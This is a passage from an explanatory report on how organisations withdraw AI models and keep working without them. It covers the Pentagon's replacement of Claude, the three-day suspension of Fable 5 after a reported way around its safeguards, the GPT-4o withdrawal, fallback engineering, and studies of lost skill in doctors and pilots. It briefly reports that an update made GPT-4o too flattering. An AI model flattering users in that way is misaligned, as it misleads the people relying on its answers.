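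Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple, and the magazine said the technical change would take minutes. Retraining the people who had learned to rely on Claude would take far longer.

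Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and experienced users know which answers to check. Kahn worried that, early in the transition, people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The most skilled users had the most to relearn, because they had built the most customised workflows. The retailer's hourly loss *L* is therefore probably highest just after a changeover and falls as people learn. A company that measures *L* in a one-hour test and multiplies it by the number of hours in six months will probably overestimate the cost of a long absence.

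#### Building a replacement during the phase-out

OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Michael told a defence conference that the department had already deployed OpenAI's models and that disruption would be "minimal" because the workflows were very similar, Perez reported in the trade publication MeriTalk. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was more cautious. He said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take over a month even to start moving the operations in Iran off Anthropic's products.

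From early March the department also had 25 heavy users of AI across five military commands test rival models. A senior official described the early results in The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). The models answered the same prompt differently, and users got the best results from each by changing the wording. A library of prompts written for Claude was therefore less useful with any other model. But the testers objected less than the department had expected, including some who had thought they would prefer Anthropic's models. These heavy users had official time to experiment, so others may have found the change harder.

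Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. In March a contractor had complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be accurate, since all the companies had released new models in the meantime, but Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to describe the move as a success. The 90% figure was a spoken estimate, with no explanation of what the department had counted.

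If it is roughly right, the department moved most of its classified work in six and a half months, much faster than Saunders expected. The certifiers may have hurried, or the estimate of 12 to 18 months may have applied only to the hardest systems. Palantir, for example, had to rebuild parts of Maven.

The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a BBC report that 정 (2026) summarises in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. That was 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline and six days after the last official one. The Korean article puts the delay at about two months, which is too long by either count. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) leaves the delay unexplained.

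Accounts of the last stage differ, particularly over Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". 정 relays a BBC account that attributes the delay to Claude's presence in many systems. It names Maven as one that had used Claude, but doesn't say when Claude was removed from it. If Michael is right, the work on Maven, which had looked like the hardest part, was finished early, and less prominent systems caused the delay. If Claude stayed in Maven longer, the 90% figure was probably too optimistic as well.

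#### Was it dependence that took seven months?

Dependence explains some of the delay, but contractors also had reason to wait for the courts. In late August a judge blocked the blacklist (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), while Anthropic was still fighting a second designation under a different law. An appeals court upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). For most of the phase-out, then, contractors could reasonably think that Claude might come back. They had to choose between committing to a rival and removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Keeping Claude easy to restore was sensible, but it slowed the removal.

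The long phase-out reduced the disruption, since staff could keep using Claude while others built the replacement, but it would have been a bad way to deal with an urgent danger. In the March memo, Davies warned that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks" to soldiers, yet the military kept using Claude in a war. Suppose a serious failure was equally likely in any month over the next two years, and Claude stayed in full use for the first seven months. The removal would have come too late for 7/24 of the expected harm, or about 29%, so *e* could be at most 0.71.

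Officials may not have believed the danger was so great. In the April memo, Davies dropped the phrase about an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Or officials may have believed the danger was that great but thought an immediate stop would be worse. An outsider can't tell which, and the break-even rule could justify the phase-out either way.

Michael later said that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". The supplier might have fallen behind its competitors. If officials had already had a second model approved for classified work in 2026, they would have had less to fear from Anthropic's restrictions and could have dropped Claude more quickly.

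### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying capabilities but fewer safeguards, was available only to selected organisations. Both models were withdrawn three days later.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the withdrawal. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing only a national security threat. Anthropic left them on, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from using them. By about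 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not to Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable the models for every customer to be sure of complying. A developer that could check its users' nationality might have been able to restrict access instead of suspending it entirely. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such checks.

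#### The 90-minute demand

The call at 1 p.m. comes closest, in these three cases, to a safety warning that a company was free to act on or ignore. Anthropic's argument for leaving the models on was mostly about *e*, the share of the harm that a shutdown would prevent. Anthropic said that Amazon's technique had found a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without it. If that is true, removing Fable 5 would have prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could have used another model.

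Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to refuse, three days after a major launch and with a stock market listing ahead. We therefore can't tell from the refusal whether the company judged the risk to be small or was reluctant to bear the cost. OpenAI's rule for its own agents is that staff pause them first unless they can identify a false alarm. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have switched the models off at 2:30 p.m. and argued afterwards. But a pause that affects the public does far more harm than stopping one internal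 agent. A company that paused at every unexplained demand would also give a great deal of power to whoever made the demands.

#### What customers could use instead

Anthropic's older models stayed available. Software that called Fable 5 was already getting error messages when *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, a post on the developer blog devtake, advised programmers to switch to one of those older models, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. It also advised them to specify the exact model in their code, because a service that chose a substitute automatically might send their requests to one they had not budgeted for. For the longer term, it recommended testing a second company's model and keeping it ready. This advice shows how little a typical customer had to change, though it isn't a record of what customers did.

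Most of them presumably went back to whatever they had been using on 8 June. Nobody had yet dismissed staff or redesigned a workflow because of Fable 5, so they were in the same position as the retailer on launch day, when going back was very easy. Customers whose products needed abilities that only Fable 5 had were worse off, as were those who had promised those abilities to others, but they had had only three days to make such promises.

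The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June, and Fable 5 returned to everyone by 1 July, about 19 days after its removal. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic offered to let the government test its most advanced models before release. It also offered to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of ways around safeguards, and a shared playbook for responding to them. If the companies agree on a scale, it would be a better starting point than a phone call for the next argument about *p* and *H*.

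### The return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been part of ChatGPT for nearly 15 months when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Ordinary users got no warning and found a different model answering when they opened ChatGPT. Companies that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept access to it.

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, many users complained on Reddit and X. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. Altman later wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their workflows.

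Part of the trouble was that the replacement, GPT-5, malfunctioned at launch. OpenAI had designed it to choose between a quick model and a slower, more careful one for each question. Altman said that this mechanism had failed for much of the first day, making GPT-5 look far less capable than it was. The protest might have been smaller if the launch had gone more smoothly.

But a better model would not have satisfied many users. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the protest for *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026). Some users had built GPT-4o into their work, while others felt a personal bond with it. Lai found that the loss of choice was a key trigger that turned individual complaints into a collective demand for users' rights. The posts can't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users, since people who hadn't noticed the change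 had no reason to post.

Personal attachment is a form of dependence that would not show up in the retailer's accounts. A company can replace its customer-service agent with another that does the job equally well, but someone who has lost a companion doesn't want a replacement, even an equally good one. People may also like the qualities that make a model worth withdrawing. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and some of the people who defended the model in August were fond of its warmth.

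OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. That figure makes the transition look easier than it was, because free users had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. But the six months since August had given most people time to get used to the newer models and OpenAI time to improve them.

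The two attempts are the closest to a fair comparison here because they involved the same company, product and model. But the notice given, the quality of the replacement and the number of people affected all changed between August and February, so nobody can say which mattered most.

### How the three withdrawals compare

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Fable 5 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
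| Time in use | More than a year | Three days | Nearly 15 months |
| Built on it | Workflows, agents, parts of Maven | Very little | Work routines and personal attachments |
| Fallback at the start | None on classified networks | Older Claude models | GPT-5, with a fault on the first day |
| Notice | Six months | Hours | None, then two weeks |
| Time to remove | About seven months | Under five hours from the directive | Same day |
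| Afterwards | Out of use | Back after about 19 days | Back within days, retired six months later |

GPT-4o had been in use for about as long as Claude had been on the Pentagon's classified networks, yet OpenAI removed it in a day. This doesn't fit the pattern one could infer from the first two columns alone, that the longer an organisation uses a model, the longer it takes to remove.

The difference was partly in who could switch the model off. OpenAI and Anthropic could each stop a model for everyone at once, whatever their customers thought. At the Pentagon, removal depended on many separate offices and contractors, and the people who had to do the work were often the ones who would miss Claude. Each of them could delay it a little. A central switch prevents that kind of delay, but it also lets a company burden other people heavily without noticing. OpenAI seems to have done this in August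 2025, when it considered the effects on itself but overlooked most of the effects on its users until their protest made those effects a problem for OpenAI too.

The time a removal takes is also a poor measure of the disruption it causes. The Pentagon took roughly as long as its leaders allowed. If Hegseth had given it a week, it might well have finished in a month, with much more work going back to Excel and perhaps serious mistakes in a war. Nobody tried stopping Claude suddenly, so we don't know how much disruption that would have caused.

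Three cases are far too few to isolate the effect of dependence. Besides how much it had built, the Pentagon differed from the other two in secrecy, size, legal uncertainty and procurement rules, and any of these differences could have slowed it down. Fable 5 had little built on it, but it also had excellent substitutes. To separate these effects, researchers would need many withdrawals in which a heavily used system had a good fallback or a lightly used one had none.

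The Air Force laboratory gave its contractors about three weeks to report every use of Anthropic's products. Breaking Defense points out that this could be difficult, because software companies build on one another's services and a user may not know that an application relies on Claude. A company with no list of where it uses an AI system might not have three weeks to make one in an emergency, and until it did, it wouldn't know what a shutdown would stop.

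## What can take over when the AI is off?

When Pentagon staff had to stop using Claude, some went back to Excel, and Fable 5's users could still use older Claude models after it became unavailable. Both groups relied on whatever they already had, but a company that prepares for a shutdown can choose its fallback in advance. The table starts with the fallback that costs least to keep ready.

| Fallback | How the switch happens | Upkeep | What may fail along with the AI |
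|---|---|---|---|
| No feature at all | Someone changes a setting | Occasional tests | The system that stores the setting |
| Fixed rules | The software takes a simpler path | Revising the rules when products or policies change | Databases that both use |
| An earlier model | The software asks for an older version | Tests, and a supplier that still offers it | The supplier's servers, and perhaps the same flaw |
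| Another supplier's model | The software sends its requests elsewhere | A second contract, spare capacity, twice the testing | A shared cloud or network |
| People | Cases go into a staff queue | Salaries and practice | The software the staff work in |

People come last because they cost the most, though on a single difficult case they may do better than anything above them.

### Doing without the feature

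A shop whose AI summarises product reviews can stop showing the summaries, and customers will read the reviews themselves. Programmers usually prepare for this with a feature flag, a setting that makes the program skip a particular piece of code when it is off, so nobody has to write or release new code. But the rest of the product must still work without the AI's output. At the retailer, the warehouse sends a replacement when the agent labels an order "lost in the post", so someone has to decide beforehand what the warehouse does with orders the agent hasn't labelled.

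Engineers call this approach graceful degradation. A service gives up its less important functions and keeps the essential ones. Meza, Gowda and colleagues (2023), in *Defcon*, compare it to an escalator that becomes a staircase when it loses power. Defcon is the system Meta uses to switch off features of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger when its servers are close to overload. Meta's engineers put a switch, which they call a knob, around each feature that users could do without for a while. They distinguish knobs from feature flags, which in their usage take effect only after a program restarts. One knob replaces an AI component with a fixed rule by turning off the model that ranks comments and showing the comments in chronological order instead.

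Product teams measure how much each knob annoys users and how much computing it saves, then assign the knob to a level. Level 3 is for surges such as New Year's Eve and should cut a product's demand for computing by 5%. Level 2 is for the loss of a whole data-centre region and should cut demand by 10%. Level 1 is for rare global emergencies and should cut it by 20%.

Meta tests all this on real users. In small tests, between 0.01% and 2% of users lose the features for 15 minutes to 36 hours, while a control group keeps them. Every quarter, Meta turns on the knobs for all of a service's users. It also steers traffic away from some data centres at peak time to bring the rest close to overload, and then turns on level 2. One such test saved 3.2% for Facebook's feed, 6% for its search, and 2% and 8% for two data stores behind them. All four are below the general 10% target, although Meza and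 colleagues explain that services have their own targets.

Users notice the difference. At level 1, people spent 11% less time in one product's app, and during a test of several products at once they sent in more problem reports than usual. On 27 October 2022, when demand for Facebook rose unexpectedly, operators turned on level 3 at about 6:35 a.m. and level 2 at about 7:15, then restored normal service at around 8:00. Meza and colleagues credit Defcon with preventing an outage that morning and in dozens of other situations.

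Meta's experience with Defcon shows that a very large company can switch off features for everyone four times a year and consider the annoyance worthwhile. It also shows that even the simplest fallback, switching features off, needs upkeep. The computing power saved by each knob changes as the products do, so each team has to test its knobs at least every three months, and senior managers recognize teams for this work at monthly meetings. But Meta built Defcon to save computing power, so its experience doesn't show how well a company would cope without a model it no longer trusts.

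How quickly a switch takes effect depends on where it is. A knob on Meta's own servers takes effect in seconds, but notifying every phone that has the app takes about 30 minutes. Meta gave its operators a simple command-line tool that depends on as few other systems as possible. This independence matters because an outage can disable internal tools too. According to *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026), Meta's internal tools failed along with its products in an October 2021 outage, which slowed the recovery.

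### Fixed rules and earlier models

The retailer's web form could answer "Where is my order?" by looking up the tracking number, and offer a return label for anything bought in the past 30 days. Because the form follows fixed rules, a cleverly worded message can't get it to pay a refund, and its mistakes are easier to find because they happen the same way every time. But someone has to revise the rules whenever the returns policy changes. The form also reads the same order database as the agent, so if an attacker has altered the database, the form will give the same wrong answers as the agent.

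Going back to an earlier model keeps most of the quality, and the switch may only require changing one line in a settings file. But the retailer will have rewritten the agent's instructions over time to suit the newer model, so it has to store the old instructions with the old model's name and test the two together now and then. The supplier also has to keep offering the old model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users only two weeks' notice before it finally retired GPT-4o.

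Software companies have a lot of practice at going back to an earlier version. In April 2026, a fault stopped Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin, from replying in some conversations at about 8% of Intercom's customers (Intercom, 2026). An automated system detected the fault and undid all recent software releases, and new conversations worked again within 12 minutes of the fault's start. But trouble returned about four hours later and lasted nearly three hours. Intercom went back to earlier software but not to an earlier AI model, and changing the model might cause other unexpected problems.

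As O'Brien and colleagues warn, an older version may have the same fault. Developers often train successive models on much of the same data and with similar methods, so a message that tricks the new model may well trick the old one. The retailer could check this before it switches by sending the older model the message that caused the trouble. If nobody knows what caused the trouble, an earlier model from the same developer isn't a safe choice.

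### Another supplier's model

A model from another company is less likely to share the flaw. To switch quickly, a company needs a routing layer, which is software that chooses which supplier receives each request. *Running a Reliable Service over Unreliable Parts* (Bhatt, 2025) describes the one at Intercom. It can get the same Anthropic model from Amazon, Google or Anthropic itself, and if one fails, it sends requests to another. If all three fail, it can use a similar OpenAI model.

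Either kind of switch works for an outage. If the model is dangerous, getting it from Google instead of Amazon doesn't help, because it is the same model on different computers. So a company with three hosts for one model is well prepared for outages but hardly prepared for a shutdown.

The main burden of keeping a second model is testing. Assembled's *Your LLM provider will go down, but you don’t have to* reports that when one supplier was down for several hours, fewer than 0.001% of requests failed because the company switched models automatically. To be able to do this, Assembled has to check its prompts on every model it might use. The Pentagon's testers ran into the same problem when rival models gave different answers to one prompt.

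#### The outage of 10 June 2025

An outage resembles a shutdown without warning, so it is a fair test of a fallback. Late on 9 June 2025, Pacific time, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. According to OpenAI, restoring everything took 15 hours and 24 minutes, partly because engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly. At the worst point of this partial outage, about 35% of requests to ChatGPT failed, as did about 25% of requests from other companies' software.

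Intercom's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025) reports that Fin answered slowly and returned errors for 18 minutes before the company moved it to another supplier. Bhatt adds that the traffic went from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's.

Zendesk (2025), which also sells customer-service software, did not switch. It recorded 33 hours of errors and delays in the products that used OpenAI, and said its engineers had not intervened because the fault was OpenAI's. The 33-hour figure probably overstates the trouble, because it includes more than 18 hours after OpenAI had recovered, and Zendesk may have waited for confirmation before closing the incident. Even so, Zendesk's customers had nearly 15 hours of intermittent trouble before OpenAI recovered.

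Each company reported its own figure, and neither published the share of conversations that failed. The companies also sell different products, so the gap between 18 minutes and 15 hours doesn't measure the benefit of a second supplier. Still, having a second supplier seems the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

#### When several suppliers fail together

A second supplier would have helped less on 3 September 2026. Tauschek's timeline, in US Eastern time, shows problems with Claude from 9:26 a.m. to 12:16 p.m. and with Grok from 9:30 a.m. until shortly after 1 p.m. OpenAI opened an incident for ChatGPT at 10:43 a.m. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes.

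That figure counts the whole of OpenAI's incident up to Claude's recovery. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the routing error behind its first problem after 34 minutes, but a second period of errors followed. A company that switched from Claude to ChatGPT as soon as Claude failed would have had more than an hour of normal service, then about half an hour of problems and perhaps some errors afterwards. It would have been better off than a company that had only Claude, but it would also have needed a second fallback for when ChatGPT failed.

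Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed its disruption on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* points out that Anthropic had agreed to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. If the failure in Memphis also stopped Claude, a company using Grok as its backup for Claude was relying on the same machines for both.

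In June 2025, a faulty update disrupted Google's cloud for about three hours. The internet company Cloudflare lost several services for almost two and a half hours because one of its products stored data with a third party that failed in the same incident. Tauschek advises companies to trace each supplier's clouds, networks and login services before treating that supplier as independent.

A second supplier can also fail because everyone turns to it at once. Some people suspected this on 3 September, though OpenAI attributed the failure to the routing error. A single retailer that stops its own agent won't have this problem. But if a developer withdrew a popular model because it was dangerous, all its customers would look for a replacement at the same time, and those without reserved capacity might not find one.

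### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Many engineers distrust fallbacks. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), Jacob Gabrielson of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing division, wrote that Amazon almost never uses them. A fallback here means a different way of getting the same result, whereas a failover moves the work to another copy of the same system. Gabrielson explains that fallback code is hard to test because tests seldom reproduce the conditions in which the main system fails. The code may not run for years, so mistakes in it stay hidden, and by the time one matters the programmers have probably forgotten how the code works. A fallback can also suddenly put a heavy load on a system that wasn't built to handle it.

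A fallback can make a failure worse, as Amazon learned around 2001 after it added delivery times to every product on its website. The database that held the times could not keep up with so many visitors, so each web server kept a cache, a local store of recent results. If the cache failed, the server would fall back to querying the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database, and it locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which relied on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the delivery times.

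Something very similar happened to OpenRouter (2026) in February 2026. The company offers many suppliers' models through one connection and moves requests elsewhere when a supplier fails. When a cache that another company ran for it failed, requests flooded OpenRouter's database, and most of them failed during a 38-minute outage. The engineers first blamed a simultaneous attack, so they did not fix the real cause, and two days later OpenRouter went down again for 35 minutes. Customers who relied on OpenRouter to keep several suppliers ready lost access to all of them at once.

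The objection is weaker for a deliberate shutdown. Gabrielson would rather make the main system more reliable, or let the sender retry the request later. Neither helps a company that has stopped its AI agent because the agent was giving out customers' addresses, so the company needs something else to do the work. Gabrielson accepts a fallback for airports, where staff must write flight times on whiteboards if the display boards fail, even though whiteboards are a poor substitute. Also, a person usually decides on a shutdown and can move the work over in stages, whereas Amazon's servers all switched within moments without anyone's approval.

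The remaining point, about disuse, is serious. If nobody has called a second supplier's model for a year, its password may have expired, its request limit may be lower than anyone remembers, or its instructions may still describe last year's refund policy.

### A standby that does some of the work

Gabrielson's answer is to run the main system and its alternative all the time and use results from both. The alternative is no longer a fallback in Amazon's sense, because it does real work every day and someone notices when it breaks. The retailer could send 10% of conversations to a second supplier's model on ordinary days, and someone would notice a wrong refund policy within hours.

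Running a standby on 10% of the work doesn't show that it can handle all of it. Amazon's engineers could have tested each cache separately without finding the fault, which appeared only when all the caches failed together. Meta found that its savings also changed with the load, because servers that have just taken over traffic start with empty caches. These are good reasons to combine frequent small tests with a full-scale test every quarter, as Meta does.

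The suppliers also need spare capacity. If two suppliers each take half of the retailer's conversations, each must be able to double its share immediately if the other fails, so the retailer needs access to twice its normal capacity. With three suppliers, each handles a third and must be able to handle half, so the total falls to one and a half times normal capacity. In general, *n* suppliers need *n* / (*n* − 1) times the normal capacity to survive the loss of one. Intercom keeps more than this. Bhatt says its reserve is enough for two to three times Fin's usual traffic, and that it was hard to get.

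Bhatt also wrote in August 2025 that Intercom had not yet needed to cause failures on purpose, because its suppliers failed often enough to test the switching regularly. The company expected to need planned tests as suppliers became more reliable.

Even a standby in regular use can fail from the same cause as the agent. AWS puts its data centres in separate groups with their own power and networks, and avoids releasing a change to several groups at the same time. The retailer could stagger its releases too, at no cost, by never updating the agent and its standby on the same day.

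### People and the backlog

Switching to people can be as simple as sending new messages to a staff queue. People won't share the model's flaws, except where they have learned to copy its answers, and they can deal with cases nobody foresaw. But they are expensive to keep and may lose the skill if they don't practise.

Human staff who take over from an AI can be cut off by the same fault, because they rely on computers too. In April 2026, a database problem at Intercom stopped its AI agent, Fin, from answering. It also stopped Fin's telephone version from transferring callers to human staff, so the calls ended with an error message. These details come from IsDown's *Fin is experiencing issues* (2026), an automatically generated summary, and may be wrong, but the weakness is plausible. A company can guard against it with a telephone number that doesn't pass through the AI.

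When people take over from an AI, there are usually too few of them. Suppose an energy supplier receives 10,000 cases a day and its AI agent handles them all. The supplier has kept 50 staff who can each handle 60 cases a day, or 3,000 in total. When the agent is off, the backlog grows by 7,000 a day, and after three days 21,000 customers are waiting.

The agent then comes back and can do 15,000 cases a day. New cases take up 10,000 of those, which leaves 5,000 a day for the backlog, so clearing it takes 21,000 / 5,000 = 4.2 days. If *A* is the number of cases arriving each day, *F* what the fallback can handle and *R* what the agent can handle on its return, the time needed to catch up after *t* days off is

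(*A* − *F*) × *t* / (*R* − *A*).

Here each day off adds another 1.4 days of catching up, so a three-day shutdown affects customers for about a week. A company that estimates its shutdown cost by multiplying the hourly loss by the hours off will leave out the catch-up time, which is more than half of that week.

The result depends heavily on *R*. If the staff keep helping, they and the agent together clear 8,000 old cases a day and finish the backlog in under three days. An agent that can do only 11,000 cases a day would need three weeks on its own. After a serious fault, the company may want to bring the agent back at half strength, 7,500 cases a day. With the staff's 3,000, that clears only 500 old cases a day, so the backlog lasts six weeks. The company may be tempted to bring the agent back at full strength before anyone is sure the repair worked.

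#### Sorting by urgency

Some of the 10,000 cases matter much more than others. Suppose 2,000 a day come from households without heating or power, and the other 8,000 are about bills and changes of address. The staff can answer cases in the order they arrive or take the urgent ones first.

| After three days | In order of arrival | Urgent cases first |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases answered | 1,800 of 6,000 | 6,000 of 6,000 |
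| Other cases answered | 7,200 of 24,000 | 3,000 of 24,000 |
| Cases waiting | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Urgent cases waiting | 4,200 | None |

Sorting doesn't shorten the backlog, but it greatly reduces the harm. A household that lost its heating late on the first day would get an answer the same day instead of waiting about two days, though people with questions about their bills would wait longer.

If the agent used to do the sorting, something else has to do it when the agent is off. A web form could ask whether the customer has heating and power. Customers may learn that ticking "no" gets a faster answer, and once more than 3,000 a day tick it, the urgent queue starts to grow too. Staff would then have to check the claims, which leaves less time to answer customers.

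Tauschek recommends deciding in advance which work can wait in a queue, which can go to a smaller model and which has to go to people. Combining fallbacks keeps the backlog much smaller. If fixed rules on the web form can settle 4,000 simple cases a day, the backlog grows by only 3,000 a day and reaches 9,000 after three days. The agent can clear that in less than two days once it is back on.

The energy supplier would need 167 staff to answer every case by hand, but only 34 to answer the urgent ones. Its 50 staff are therefore enough even if a quarter of them are ill or on holiday, provided that each can still handle 60 cases a day.

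## Can people still do the work after an AI has been doing it?

People who haven't done a job for two years will probably be slower at it, and they may miss mistakes they would once have caught. If the energy supplier's 50 staff have slowed from 60 cases a day each to 40, they can barely answer the 2,000 urgent cases, and they will fall behind if one person is off sick.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this is hard to avoid. The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to step in when something went wrong, so the operators lost their daily practice but still had to handle the hardest cases. A skilled operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to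 correct. After a long time spent only watching, the skilled operator may handle the plant like a beginner. The plant is also likely to be malfunctioning when the operator steps in, which makes it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy adjustment.

Operators who run a plant by hand also know what it has been doing for the past hour. Bainbridge noted that some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over without warning has no time for that. At the retailer, staff who took over from the agent at midnight would find hundreds of half-finished conversations and would not know what anyone had promised.

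Unlike Bainbridge's operators, the retailer's ten remaining staff get daily practice at hard cases by dealing with difficult complaints. They have kept that skill but lost their skill at ordinary cases, which make up most of the work when the agent is off. This is probably the better position, since ordinary cases are easier to relearn.

Bainbridge bases her argument on earlier studies and gives no figures for how quickly people lose a skill. Most direct measurements of this loss come from medicine and aviation.

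### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor views the inside of the bowel through a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced one at the end of 2021, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

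Before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without it, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop of six percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists instead. They did 1,382 of the study's examinations in the second period, with and without AI, and 795 in the first. The later patients were somewhat younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall. But they did not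 know why 37% of the patients had come, and they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. One clinic's rate fell by 12 points from an unusually high 39.7%, and that starting rate may have been partly luck.

Doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before anyone had it. If the tool helped and the patients were alike, doctors using it should have exceeded their earlier rate. The shortfall could be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

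Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. The difference matters for a shutdown because an inattentive doctor might recover within days of learning that the tool is gone for good, while one who has lost the skill would need retraining.

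Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, warned against treating the result as a reason to give up AI. They think doctors may be putting less effort into scanning each frame and more into examining every part of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this shift becomes dangerous only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed proper trials.

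#### Norway and Japan

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI. At least two other studies have measured skill after exposure, and neither found a loss.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, though the increase almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors.

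This is reassuring but does not rule out a real loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%. That would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different things.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the effect may wear off once the tool is gone. If so, an organisation that switches off its AI would perform worst at the start. The Norwegian study would probably have missed a bad first week, because it averaged each doctor's results over many examinations.

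Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But doctors tend to improve over three years, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

### Airline pilots without the map

Pilots are a better test of long dependence because many have spent most of their careers with automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flight hours in a simulator and took away their automated systems one by one.

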